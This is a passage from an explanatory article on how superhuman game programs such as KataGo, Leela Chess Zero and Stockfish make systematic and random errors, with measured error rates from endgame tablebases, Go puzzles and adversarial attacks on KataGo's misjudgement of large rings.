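The open programs with this weakness all combine convolutional networks with AlphaZero-style self-play, so either could be responsible. Tseng and colleagues tried to find out which by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points. In each layer, every patch can draw on information from any other, whereas in a convolutional network information has to travel from neighbour to neighbour.

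The team trained the new program from scratch on its own self-play games. They estimated its rating at 3,974 with 65,536 visits per move, slightly above 3,877, the highest human rating on record at the time. It also won two of three games against professionals. The team then trained the original adversary further against this program, and the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Without the extra training, the adversary won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits, a setting where the program was weaker than the best humans.

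The transformer remained highly vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board and misjudged a ring that the team had constructed on an 11 by 11 board. These results count against the explanation that its 16 layers were too few to analyse a large ring, because smaller boards should then have been easier. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

They conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution, but convolution might still make it worse. The team also trained a convolutional program with the same settings, and it became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. They take this as a hint that transformers may be slightly more robust. The experiment doesn't rule out Wu's more general point about counting methods that take little computation,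 since a transformer could also add up contributions without tracking what it has already counted. When Wu proposed his explanation, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

Both programs became vulnerable to the ring attack early in training, and the vulnerability showed no sign of decreasing as they got stronger. Ordinary self-play therefore did not correct the error in either network. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, but they also mention deep learning in general. Besides self-play, their transformer shared KataGo's inputs, output layers and search, so the experiment cannot isolate self-play as the cause.

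### How far the remaining errors cluster

If this argument is right, a strong program's remaining mistakes should be concentrated in a few kinds of position. The adversary's training shows that KataGo had more than one such weakness. About 40% of the way through training, the adversary could beat the 2022 network, when it played without search, by attacking large groups that were short of liberties. It surrounded them with single stones that KataGo could have captured at once. Most of these groups were not rings. This method almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The adversary later switched mainly to attacking rings, which eventually worked even against that much search.

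The network without search clearly misjudged some large groups that did not form a ring, which complicates Wu's account a little. Rings may be only the most persistent case of a wider problem with large groups.

Not every remaining error necessarily belongs to a cluster. Wang and colleagues, drawing on conversations with Wu, say that the best programs still commonly make complex mistakes that are hard to categorise. They think correcting these may simply require a stronger program. Adversaries give a biased sample of errors, because their training rewards them only for mistakes they can cause repeatedly. They will find clusters if there are any, but they reveal little about how many other mistakes the program makes.

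### Games decided by parity

In some games, such as Nim, AlphaZero-style programs make mistakes in common positions. Nim players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is in a losing position if every column contains an even number of 1s. Otherwise, that player can win by making the number of 1s in every column even.

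Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The columns contain two, one and two 1s, so the player to move can win. Removing two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, so every column has an even number of 1s.

This rule is difficult to approximate because every heap matters. Whatever the sizes of the other heaps, exactly one size of the last heap makes the position lost for the player to move. A network that ignores one heap therefore cannot identify the lost positions. If the heaps have random sizes from zero to seven, always guessing that the player to move is winning will be right seven times out of eight. But this guess is useless for choosing a move, because a winning move must leave the opponent in one of the lost positions.

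Such exceptions come up constantly in well-played games, so a shortage of examples does not explain why a network would fail to learn the rule. Kong and colleagues summarise two earlier works. Zhou and Riis (2022) argued that AlphaZero-style programs can become "champions" at games of this type, meaning that they play effectively, without becoming "experts". Riis (2024) suggested that a network cannot recover the rule in Nim from a single position, and proposed showing it several recent positions together.

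Kong and colleagues tried this remedy in Chomp, which also has an exact mathematical rule for lost positions. In sample games on square boards, a program with ordinary AlphaZero training found the right move on every winning turn. The first player can win on these boards by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. No equally simple strategy is known for rectangular boards in general. On boards of 9 by 10 and 10 by 11, the program's first move was wrong in all 60 test games on each board.

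Showing the network several recent positions did not help. On the 9 by 10 board, the share of moves that matched the solver's fell from 61% to 48%, and on the larger board it stayed just below half. When the researchers instead added the solver's moves to the training targets, the share rose to 95% on the smaller board and 100% on the larger one. The network could therefore choose nearly all the right moves in these games, but self-play had not trained it to. Longer self-play might still succeed. Even the program trained with the solver missed some winning moves from random positions on the larger board.

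### A shortcut that programmers wrote

Systematic errors can also arise without any learning. Many chess engines that use alpha-beta search save time through null-move pruning. Before searching a player's moves in a position, the engine lets that player pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches the result to a reduced depth. If the player still does well enough, the engine assumes that a real move would do at least as well and skips the full search of that position.

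This assumption is usually safe, because an extra move is nearly always useful in chess. It fails in zugzwang, where a player would be fine if they could pass but every legal move worsens their position. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e6, Black has only a king on e8, and White pushes the pawn to e7. Black's only legal move is king to f7. White then moves the king to d7, and the pawn becomes a queen on White's next move.

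If Black could pass after the push, the game would be a draw, because White would have to either stalemate Black by moving the king to e6 or lose the pawn. An engine that applied null-move pruning here would score the position as at least a draw for Black and miss White's win. Searching deeper after the pass would not correct the error, because the resulting position is drawn.

The error is systematic because it recurs across positions of this kind, although it involves neither self-play nor a neural network. It is easier to guard against than KataGo's ring error because programmers know exactly what the shortcut assumes. Many engines turn off null-move pruning when the player to move has only a king and pawns, since most zugzwangs occur in such endgames. Some also check a suspicious result with a second search that does not start with a pass.

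## Where random lapses come from and what search does to them

If a program blunders in a position and then plays it correctly on a replay, something must have changed between the two attempts. Strong programs contain several sources of randomness, some of which their programmers added deliberately.

### Chance inside the program

After a search, an AlphaZero-style program can play the move with the most visits or draw a move at random. Wang and colleagues describe a version of the draw in which each move's chance is proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a good move has 90 visits and a blunder has 10. At τ = 1, the program blunders one time in ten. At τ = 0.5, the counts are squared, so the odds become 8,100 to 100 and the chance of a blunder falls to 1.2%. At τ = 0.1, it is below one in a billion. Sampling at a low temperature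 is therefore dangerous mainly when the right move has only slightly more visits than a worse one. With visits split 60 to 40, the program still plays the worse move 1.7% of the time at τ = 0.1.

Another source is the orientation in which the program presents the board to its network. Under the rules of Go, a position can be rotated or reflected into eight equivalent orientations, but a trained network's outputs differ slightly between them. With the settings in KataGo's example file, *gtp_example.cfg*, the program picks an orientation at random for its network evaluations unless the user turns this off. For the current position, KataGo can average the move probabilities over several orientations. Deeper in the search tree, an unlucky orientation may make a strong reply look weak, and the search then spends its visits on other moves.

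The same file sets KataGo to use six search threads, which explore one tree at the same time. Each thread chooses its path using the results the others have finished by then. A small delay in one thread can therefore change which position another examines next, and that difference affects later visits. Wang and colleagues note that extra threads also tend to weaken play at a fixed number of visits, although they allow more visits in the same time.

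A short thinking time can end a search just before it finds the right move. KataGo's example settings file allows 500 visits per move, but KataGo moves sooner if the clock requires it. It also cuts its search to 40% of the usual amount when it estimates its winning chances at above 95%, so that human opponents wait less. This works well in most won games, but the estimate is typically above 99% even while one of KataGo's rings is in danger, so the cut applies then too. According to the file, this feature should be turned off for controlled matches.

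A tester can remove most of this variation by using one thread, a fixed number of visits and a fixed random seed. But a blunder caused by unlucky noise may then repeat on every replay, as with the deterministic chess engines.

Stored results can similarly lead a tester to mistake a random lapse for a systematic error. KataGo keeps network evaluations in memory, so a second search of a position may reuse evaluations affected by the first search's random choices. The clear_cache command deletes these evaluations so that the next search makes new random choices.

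### Faults outside the program

Some losses are unrelated to how a program judges positions. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for Generals.io, an online game in which players spread armies over a partly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. The program came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings. It also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, an earlier program that had learned the game, and a connection failure on the researchers' side caused its only loss.

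Better training would not have prevented that loss. The program was not short of time either. In a check of 23 games, it needed at most 45 milliseconds per turn after the first, and the game allows 500. If the loss counts, the program failed in 4.3% of these games. If it doesn't, the program won all 22 remaining games, but a program with a true loss rate of 5% or even 10% would still be fairly likely to do that. Software faults can also cause lapses, and one reportedly made Deep Blue play a random move.

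The program also lost 192 of 1,069 rated games against people in a two-month period. Those losses may not all involve mistakes, because both players move at once and neither sees the whole map, so a sound move can turn out badly. This can't explain losses in Go and chess, where players take turns and see the whole board.

### Why averaging removes noise and keeps bias

Search suppresses noise because it bases each choice on many evaluations. Suppose a program makes n independent estimates of a position's value. Each estimate is wrong by the same amount b, the bias, plus a random error with mean zero and variance v. The average of the estimates is then wrong by b plus the average of the random errors, which has variance v/n. The mean squared error of the average is therefore

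b² + v/n

If values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and the random error has a typical size of 0.2, then its variance v is 0.04. Averaging n = 400 estimates reduces the variance to v/n = 0.0001, so the typical random error falls to 0.01. A bias of 0.15 stays at 0.15 however many estimates are averaged.

The effect on the choice of move can be dramatic. Suppose one move is truly 0.1 better than another, and the program plays whichever has the higher average. If the random errors follow a normal distribution, it chooses the worse move this often:

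| | One estimate per move | 400 estimates per move |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 36% | almost never |
| Network overrates the worse move by 0.15 | 57% | 99.98% |

Averaging nearly eliminates the error when there is no bias, but when the bias is larger than the true difference, averaging turns a mistake that happens slightly more than half the time into one that happens almost every time. If the worse move is a blunder, more search pushes p(s) towards 0 without the bias and towards 1 with it. A program that searches more should therefore make fewer errors in total, but a larger share of them should be repeatable.

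### Where tree search departs from a plain average

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's design, averages its evaluations much as KataGo does, according to the project's *Alphazero Primer*. But the evaluations in one search are not independent, because most of the positions searched share most of their stones or pieces.

If the random errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρv + (1 − ρ)v/n. With v = 0.04 and a modest correlation of 0.25, the typical error after 400 estimates is about 0.1, which is ten times as large as in the independent case, and further visits hardly reduce it.

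The search also uses its existing estimates to choose which moves to examine, and averaging cannot correct the estimate for a move it never examines. KataGo's documentation page *Other Methods Implemented in KataGo* shows three positions in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. If a rival move had nearly all the remaining probability and the value estimates stayed constant, the move with 0.008% would get its first visit under Wu's selection rule only after about five million visits to the rival.

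Other departures from plain averaging help the program. As results come in, the search visits the replies that look best for each side more often, so the average moves towards the value under best play. When a line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the exact result instead of the network's estimate.

KataGo also tries to correct some of the network's bias during the search. It compares the network's estimate of a position with the average from the search below it, and groups positions that have the same last two moves and the same pattern of stones in the 5 by 5 area around the latest move. If the network has so far rated the positions in a group higher than the search has, KataGo lowers its estimates for the whole group. This can help only if the deeper search is more accurate. If the network overrates every position below a threatened ring by the same amount, its estimate matches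 the search average and KataGo makes no correction.

### When the search reaches the capture

Search can correct a systematic error once it looks far enough ahead to get past the positions the network misjudges. For example, a Go network that misjudges rings of stones no longer makes that error in positions where the ring has been captured.

The early-pass attack on KataGo shows how little search can be needed to correct a lapse. The adversary won 99.9% of games against the 2022 network playing without search. KataGo's mistake was to pass when its opponent could win at once by also passing, so a search only had to look two moves ahead to see the final score. With eight visits, KataGo still lost 88% of games to a version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly, but with 32 or more visits it was no longer vulnerable to the attack.

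Rings take much longer because the capture is further away. Wang and colleagues reran KataGo at its last chance to win in ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move, and in six more where this chance came only three moves before the capture. The table shows how many of these positions KataGo solved at each budget.

| Visits | Solved out of 10 | Solved out of 6 with a three-move trap |
|---|---|---|
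| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The last of the six three-move traps needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits. Even a trap this short can take that much search because the policy network has to propose the right moves for both sides, and a move's average value changes slowly. If the first 1,000 visits below a move returned +0.98, it takes another 980 visits returning −1 to bring the average down to zero.

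An adversary can respond by setting its traps earlier. In 25 games that KataGo lost with ten million visits per move, the last chance to save the ring came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014). It helps explain why the ring attack still works against budgets that would have solved most of the positions in the table:

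| KataGo's visits per move | Search threads | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 1,024 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The fall from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be due to chance. The gap between 82% and 72% is only five games, so it is weak evidence that the last tenfold increase helped. The number of threads also changed, which may have weakened KataGo somewhat in the last row.

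The win rate understates how often KataGo went wrong. In one set of 50 games at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, but the Go expert found that in five of those it had been winning before it let a trapped ring escape. KataGo had therefore reached a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games. The adversary's search had assumed that KataGo would play without looking ahead. When the team had the adversary simulate KataGo's search too, it found a winning move in all five positions, using 100 simulated visits or fewer in three of them.

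More search makes KataGo harder to beat in this way, but the computation required rises very quickly. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and even at a billion visits KataGo still lost some of the positions it had lost at a million.

### Lapses in fast games and on phones

Most people play against programs that search far less than this. A phone or a fast game may leave time for only a few dozen visits, so random lapses are a real possibility. Averaging 16 independent estimates reduces noise of 0.2 only to 0.05, and correlated errors leave more noise than that. Some programs are no longer superhuman with so little search, since KataGo needs around 128 visits to surpass the best humans. But over a wide range of search budgets, a program outplays every person and its search is still noisy enough to change which move it picks.

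Good measurements of how often repeated searches of the same position disagree are hard to find. In one of the ten positions that Wang and colleagues tested, KataGo preferred a winning move at 50,000 and 250,000 visits, but at 100,000 it preferred a move that did not settle the game. This may be random variation, but the team reports only one result per visit budget and disregarded the randomness of the search, so the budget itself could also be the cause.

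A better test would run many fresh searches of each position at the same budget, clearing the stored results every time. If p is the chance of a blunder in a position, the probability that exactly one of two such searches blunders is 2p(1 − p). Averaged over ordinary play, this is twice the random part of the program's error. Without an oracle to identify blunders, a tester can only see whether the two moves differ. Two different moves may both be correct, so half the rate of disagreement is an upper limit on the random part.

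## How often each kind of error occurs

How common a weakness looks depends on whether we count failures per encounter, per game or per move. Suppose a Go program meets one kind of position in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary games and blunders in 97% of those encounters. If opponents always exploit the blunder and win, the program loses just under 0.1% of its ordinary games this way. If it makes 100 moves per game, the blunder accounts for about 0.001% of its moves.

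Small error rates per move can also add up over a game. A program that blundered on 0.1% of its moves, independently each time, would blunder at least once in 9.5% of games in which it made 100 moves. It would still win some of those games, because opponents miss chances too. Reliably measuring mistakes per move requires an oracle, so the best figures come from small games and endgames.

### Connect Four and Chomp

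Kong and colleagues trained their AlphaZero-style programs three times for each game, with different random seeds. The final versions played 60 games against themselves in each setting, and the team checked the moves with an exact solver. They also tested a few dozen positions produced by random legal moves.

| | Moves matching the solver in full games | Games without a mismatch | Matches in random positions |
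|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1,700 of 2,165 (78.5%) | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 (59%) |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 487 of 800 (60.9%) | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 (50%) |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 484 of 1,021 (47.4%) | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 (40%) |

In Connect Four, the solver rejected 21.5% of the program's moves. The blunder rate may be lower, because the solver also rejects moves that win more slowly than necessary. Some of the rejected moves were certainly blunders, since the true result of a sample game swung repeatedly between a win, a draw and a loss.

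In Chomp, every mismatch turns a winning position into a losing one. The 60 games on the smaller board contained 313 such moves, or about five per game, and the 60 on the larger board contained 537, or about nine per game. Counting lost games would have shown only 60 mistakes on each board, because each game has one loser. Most of the blunders went unpunished because the program was playing itself and the other side soon blundered too.

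These errors depend heavily on the kind of board. The program made none in its sample games on square boards, but on each rectangular board all 60 games began with a wrong move from the same position. Those 60 games are in effect repeats of one test, and the error recurred in all three training runs. Programs learn the rule behind Chomp poorly through self-play, so these rates should not be taken as typical of Go or chess.

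These are also small research programs. Kong and colleagues compared them with solvers, so the results don't show whether the programs could beat the best human players. The researchers conclude that the Connect Four program could not identify the right opening move, although the game has been solved since 1988. Adding the solver's moves to its training raised its rate of matching the solver to only 84.9%, and it still never completed a game without a mismatch. KataGo and Leela Chess Zero have had far more training, so their error rates have to be measured separately.

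### Chess endgames with and without search

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on about 20.7 million endgame positions with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They kept only positions where the choice of move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake only if it did. Their strong network had a self-play rating of 3,062. Haque (2021), a longer thesis with the same title, adds results for larger search budgets.

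| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes by the network alone | With 400 visits | With 1,600 visits | Mistakes per million at 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 | 89 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 | 29 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 | 18 |
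| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three pieces in total | 54,031 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, the network alone made a mistake in about 1 position in 435. With 400 visits the rate fell to 1 in 29,000, and with 1,600 visits to 1 in 232,000. These averages weight every position equally, but real games reach some positions far more often than others, so they are not the rates at which Leela Chess Zero would blunder in the endgames of its own games.

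The mistakes cluster by type of endgame. Pawn against pawn made up 23% of the positions but accounted for 59% of the mistakes at 400 visits, and its error rate was about thirty times that of pawn against queen. Mistakes also cluster within an endgame. In queen against rook, the program with 400 visits made mistakes in 0.029% of drawn positions and 0.0014% of won ones.

How often the network makes mistakes also depends on how far away checkmate is. Haque and colleagues sorted won positions by the number of moves to checkmate under best play, and drawn positions by the longest mate that could follow a losing move. Without search, the network made mistakes even when the mate was close, but with 400 visits it made mistakes in queen against rook only when the mate was far away. In a later talk, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) put the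 distance at which these mistakes begin at about 35 moves, counting each side's moves separately.

The network's error rate was highest at distances that few positions share, which fits the idea that programs learn rare positions badly. However, the team measured rarity by counting positions in the tablebase, and left counting how often each distance came up in training to later work. With search, the error rate was no longer linked to rarity.

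Haque also compared the mistakes at different search budgets. When a deeper search chose a wrong move, the smaller searches and the network alone had usually chosen wrongly too. In one position, White is in check from a rook and has a pawn one step from promotion. Two king moves win, but the network preferred a third move that only draws, and the search kept choosing it until about 12,000 visits. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a chess position in which Leela Chess Zero still missed a winning sequence after more than a million search steps. These examples show that some errors persist, but they don't establish how common such errors are.

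Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since version 12, which makes its mistakes useful to compare with those of Leela Chess Zero. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested both engines on 17 kinds of endgame with up to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish blundered in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela blundered in 1.32% and 1.07%. The team aimed to match the engines at a rating of 2,850, the highest that Stockfish's rating setting allowed, so these figures may not describe Stockfish at full strength.

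Both engines had their highest error rate in drawn positions with queen against rook (9.6% for Stockfish and 4.6% for Leela Chess Zero), and both also did badly with bishop and knight against a pawn. But in won positions with rook against rook, Stockfish's error rate was about seven times Leela Chess Zero's (1.63% against 0.23%), and in drawn positions with queen and rook against a pawn, Leela Chess Zero's was about six times Stockfish's (3.44% against 0.54%). The clustering of errors therefore comes partly from the endgame itself and partly from the engine.

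When White had a winning position with queen and rook against a lone pawn, Stockfish's error rate was about 0.39% if White was attacking the pawn and 0.08% if the pawn was safe. Human players would rarely miss the chance to capture an attacked pawn. Leela Chess Zero made slightly fewer mistakes when the pawn was under attack, and Stockfish also made fewer in six of the other seven endgames with a lone black pawn. An opponent would therefore need to know both the engine and the endgame to exploit the pattern.

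Sadmine and colleagues then allowed both engines a search of 400 positions in four of the most uneven sets. Both made far fewer mistakes and the gap between them narrowed, but Leela Chess Zero still made fewer. The rates also depend on the version of the program. Without search, Leela Chess Zero blundered in about 0.96% of the queen-against-queen positions in these tests but in 0.15% of those in the earlier tests, which used a different version and selected positions differently.

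### Go endgames and the missing measurement

Nobody can build tablebases for Go like those for chess, because a Go board does not empty as the game goes on. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) instead uses endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the contested areas into independent parts, so an exact solver can analyse each part and combine the results. In the 22 original puzzles, White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play, so any losing move is a blunder.

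KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58.2% of these puzzles without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits. The team also altered some of the puzzles slightly for the solver and took 126 positions from perfectly played continuations. KataGo chose a winning move in 94.3% of those positions without search and in 98.3% with 100 visits. The original puzzles usually have only one or two winning moves, while the later positions often have between four and ten. The choice of endgames can therefore change a program's error rate by a factor of about fifteen, as it did here with 100 visits.

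KataGo loses games more often than even the 98.3% figure implies. In matches against the solver from 120 won positions, KataGo won 109 games and lost 11, a success rate of 90.8%. The solver won all 120 when the sides were reversed. KataGo had to keep finding correct moves for the rest of each game, so a low failure rate on single moves led to a much higher rate of lost games. Husna and Müller give the search budget in these matches as 500 visits, while the slides of the 2024 talk give 100.

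KataGo also makes both kinds of error on the puzzles. Its choices vary between runs, so Husna and Müller ran each single-move test five times. With 100 visits, it succeeded in 81 of 110 attempts at the 22 original puzzles, an average of 16.2 puzzles per run. Because 81 is not a multiple of five, KataGo must have solved at least one puzzle in some runs and failed it in others. When the team raised the budget in steps to 102,400 visits, the success rate at first improved and then got worse. They suspect that in several positions KataGo found a correct move largely by chance.

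In another puzzle, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with 200,000 visits. It switched between three other moves, all of which lose. Comparison with the oracle shows that it made the same error each time by missing the winning move, but a tester who only checked whether KataGo repeated its move would have taken this for random variation. KataGo estimated its winning chances at 30% to 34%, although the position was won.

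No published study appears to have measured what share of a superhuman system's mistakes is random rather than systematic. The tablebase tests by Haque and colleagues cannot be used to calculate this share, because they ran Leela Chess Zero on a single thread to make its choices repeatable. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) also uses a deterministic setup, and it compares the program's evaluations of related positions instead of counting blunders. Wang and colleagues replayed positions that KataGo had already lost to an adversary, so their sample was chosen for persistent errors.

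Husna and Müller came closest, but they report only averages, minimums and maximums for each set of puzzles. If they had reported the results of all five runs for each position, readers could roughly estimate the two parts in the variance formula, but only for those puzzles. Extending the estimate to ordinary play would require positions from ordinary games and an oracle that can judge them. Nobody has such an oracle for the opening or middle game of Go or chess.

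### Rings in ordinary games

Wu guesses that the kind of position that exposes KataGo's best-known weakness arises in less than 0.1% of games, and this is the only figure for its frequency. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he adds that, as far as he can tell, a notable case occurs only once every few years in top professional tournaments and leagues, and Go commentators usually treat it as news.

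Multiplying 0.1% by the adversary's win rate of 97.3% at 4,096 visits suggests that rings cost KataGo fewer than 1 ordinary game in 1,000.

The true figure could be much lower. An ordinary opponent may not notice that the ring is in danger, or may lack the surrounding stones needed to capture it. The adversary had also learned which rings KataGo would neglect, so its rings are not a random sample of those that occur naturally. Nobody has measured how often KataGo fails to save a threatened ring in ordinary play. But these uncertainties are far too small to explain why the error loses KataGo less than 0.1% of ordinary games and 97% of forced ones.

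### What match records can rule out

A match against professionals would almost certainly miss a weakness this rare. ELF OpenGo, one of the programs that misjudge rings, won all 20 of its games against professional players. If a program loses each game independently with probability p, it wins 20 in a row with probability

(1 − p)²⁰

A program that loses 13.9% of its games still has a 5% chance of winning 20 in a row. At 95% confidence, ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record therefore rules out only loss rates above about 14%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would have needed almost 3,000 consecutive wins.

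If threatened rings arise in 0.1% of games, a 20-game match has only a 2% chance of including at least one. Much longer matches are hard to arrange, and the best players are rarely tested seriously against clearly superhuman programs. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews someone who calls KataGo's match with Shin Jinseo the first between the top human player and a program already known to be superhuman.

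Even thousands of games would not help if no opponent aimed for rings. The 95% limit assumes that future games will be like past ones, and an adversary breaks that assumption.

Programs thought to be almost perfect can also make frequent mistakes. Marvin and Softwari, the two top programs for Awari, a game in which players move seeds around a row of pits, had this reputation before researchers solved the game. Husna and Müller recount that when Romein and Bal later checked the programs' moves against a complete database, Marvin had played a correct move in only 82% of cases and Softwari in 87%.

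### Mistakes by professional Go players

Professional Go players reduce their chance of winning on most moves, by a strong program's estimate. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed the first 30 moves of 25,033 professional games played from 2015 to 2019, a total of 750,990 moves by 1,242 players. For each move, it compared the player's chance of winning after the move played with the chance after Leela Zero's preferred move.

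Before February 2017, when the first public program of this strength appeared, the professionals' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than Leela Zero's choices. Over each player's 15 or so opening moves, this adds up to about 37 points, though the opponent gives up a similar amount. After the program's release, the average gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%.

Choi and colleagues also counted larger errors, which they define as moves where a player's winning chance falls by at least 10 points from the player's previous move. Players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer of these per game, and the worst mistake in a game became 4 to 7 points smaller. Younger players improved more. Players in China and South Korea also improved more than those in Japan, where there was less interest in the new programs. This difference between countries makes a general rise in playing standards a less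 likely explanation.

The speed of the improvement suggests that many of the earlier errors were systematic. Professionals had long relied on established opening sequences, and they could correct a shared misjudgement once a program revealed it. Random slips should have been harder to remove through study. The data do not confirm this explanation, because they show only the move that someone played in each position, and nobody asked the same player to choose again.

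These figures are not comparable to a chess engine's 1 mistake in 29,000 positions. A loss of 2.47 points in estimated winning chances is usually not a blunder, and the estimates came from another program, Leela Zero, which can be wrong. If a professional defended a ring that Leela Zero wrongly evaluated as safe, this method could count a necessary move as a mistake. The opening also ends before most large rings could form, so the study provides little evidence about the positions in which KataGo is weakest.

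Endgame tablebases allow a fairer comparison in chess. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) applies much the same definition of a mistake to recorded human games and reports non-trivial error rates in simple endgames, even for the world's best players. Haque and colleagues instead tested all the positions in each endgame, so a direct comparison would need Leela Chess Zero to play the same positions as the people.

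## How the errors are found

A tester can replay a position many times, but someone watching a match usually sees a mistake only once. Two famous mistakes, by Deep Blue in 1997 and AlphaGo in 2016, show how little an observer can learn from a single error.

### Deep Blue's rook move and AlphaGo's loss

In the first game of the 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, Deep Blue made a strange rook move, and its team resigned after Kasparov's reply. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers who built the machine, recalled in an interview broadcast by UALR Public Radio (2014) that Deep Blue was clearly going to lose eventually. He said it was calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second it switched to a completely different one.

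In his book *Behind Deep Blue*, Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the designers, wrote that a bug made the machine move its rook to d1 instead of f5. The same bug had already lost a pawn for a related machine, Deep Blue Jr, in a training match. A colleague fixed it that night, after it had troubled the team for over a month. BB+ quotes the relevant passages in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*

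The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* gives a more dramatic version, also attributed to a designer, in which a glitch stopped Deep Blue from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it played one at random. The passages BB+ quotes mention the bug but not a random choice, and BB+ asks what it means to say Deep Blue "intended" the other move.

These accounts connect the bug with how the machine settled on its final move, not with any feature of the position. If that is right, a replay would probably have produced the other rook move, and no opponent could have set up a position to trigger the bug. The move was therefore most likely a random error, even though the bug stayed in the code for a month and affected at least two games. If Campbell is right that the game was already lost, the move was not a blunder in the sense used here.

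Kasparov could not have known this. In a radio essay for the University of Houston, Boyd recounts the writer Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took the odd move for a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence. Deep Blue won two of the remaining five games and drew three. Boyd adds that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play.

AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol, in the fourth game of their match, looks more like an error of judgement. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), AlphaGo had not predicted Lee's 78th move, which commentators called brilliant, and then made an error.

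The policy network may have given Lee's move such a low probability that the search hardly examined it. In that case AlphaGo would probably have made a mistake on most replays. Or the position may have been so complicated that small differences between searches led to different replies, some of them correct. The game record fits both explanations. To choose between them, someone would have to restart AlphaGo from the position after move 78 several times and then try similar positions. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders cannot do this.

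### What years of use did not reveal

KataGo has been public since 2019, so anyone can replay its games. According to Wang and colleagues, many amateurs and professionals have played against it and used it to analyse their own games. To the team's knowledge, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings before their attack.

Much of this is because rings are rare. If threatened rings arise in 0.1% of ordinary games, the upper end of Wu's guess, a person who plays 500 games against KataGo has about a 40% chance of meeting one. The player must then see that the ring can be captured and capture it. If someone checked the position with KataGo afterwards, it would probably have rated the ring as safe.

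Expert testers can speed up the search. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell says that grandmasters, in particular Joel Benjamin, played against Deep Blue to pinpoint its weaknesses. The team then tried to describe and correct each weakness, although some were hard to fix because part of the program was built into the chips. But experts tend to test for weaknesses they can imagine. Wang's team included a Go expert but learned of the problem with rings only after their adversary had started to exploit it.

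Their project began when one member built by hand the position described earlier, with several separate black groups. It showed that KataGo had blind spots, but no opponent could count on reaching it in a game. The team therefore trained a program to find a weakness that it could expose through ordinary legal moves.

### Training an opponent for one program

During training, the adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read the numbers inside it. KataGo stayed frozen, so it did not learn from its losses. Anyone who can run a copy of a program can attack it under these conditions.

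In self-play, one network plays both sides and learns from both sides' turns. Here the adversary played against KataGo and learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. The adversary's network started from random weights and was small, needing only about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's 2022 network.

An ordinary AlphaZero-style search uses one network to predict the moves of both sides. The adversary's search instead used its own network on its own turns and drew a move from KataGo's policy network on KataGo's turns.

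This change makes traps attractive. Suppose the adversary has a move that wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo defends. Against perfect play the move is worth −1. If KataGo's policy network ignores the threat 95% of the time, the adversary's search values the move at

0.95 × (+1) + 0.05 × (−1) = +0.90

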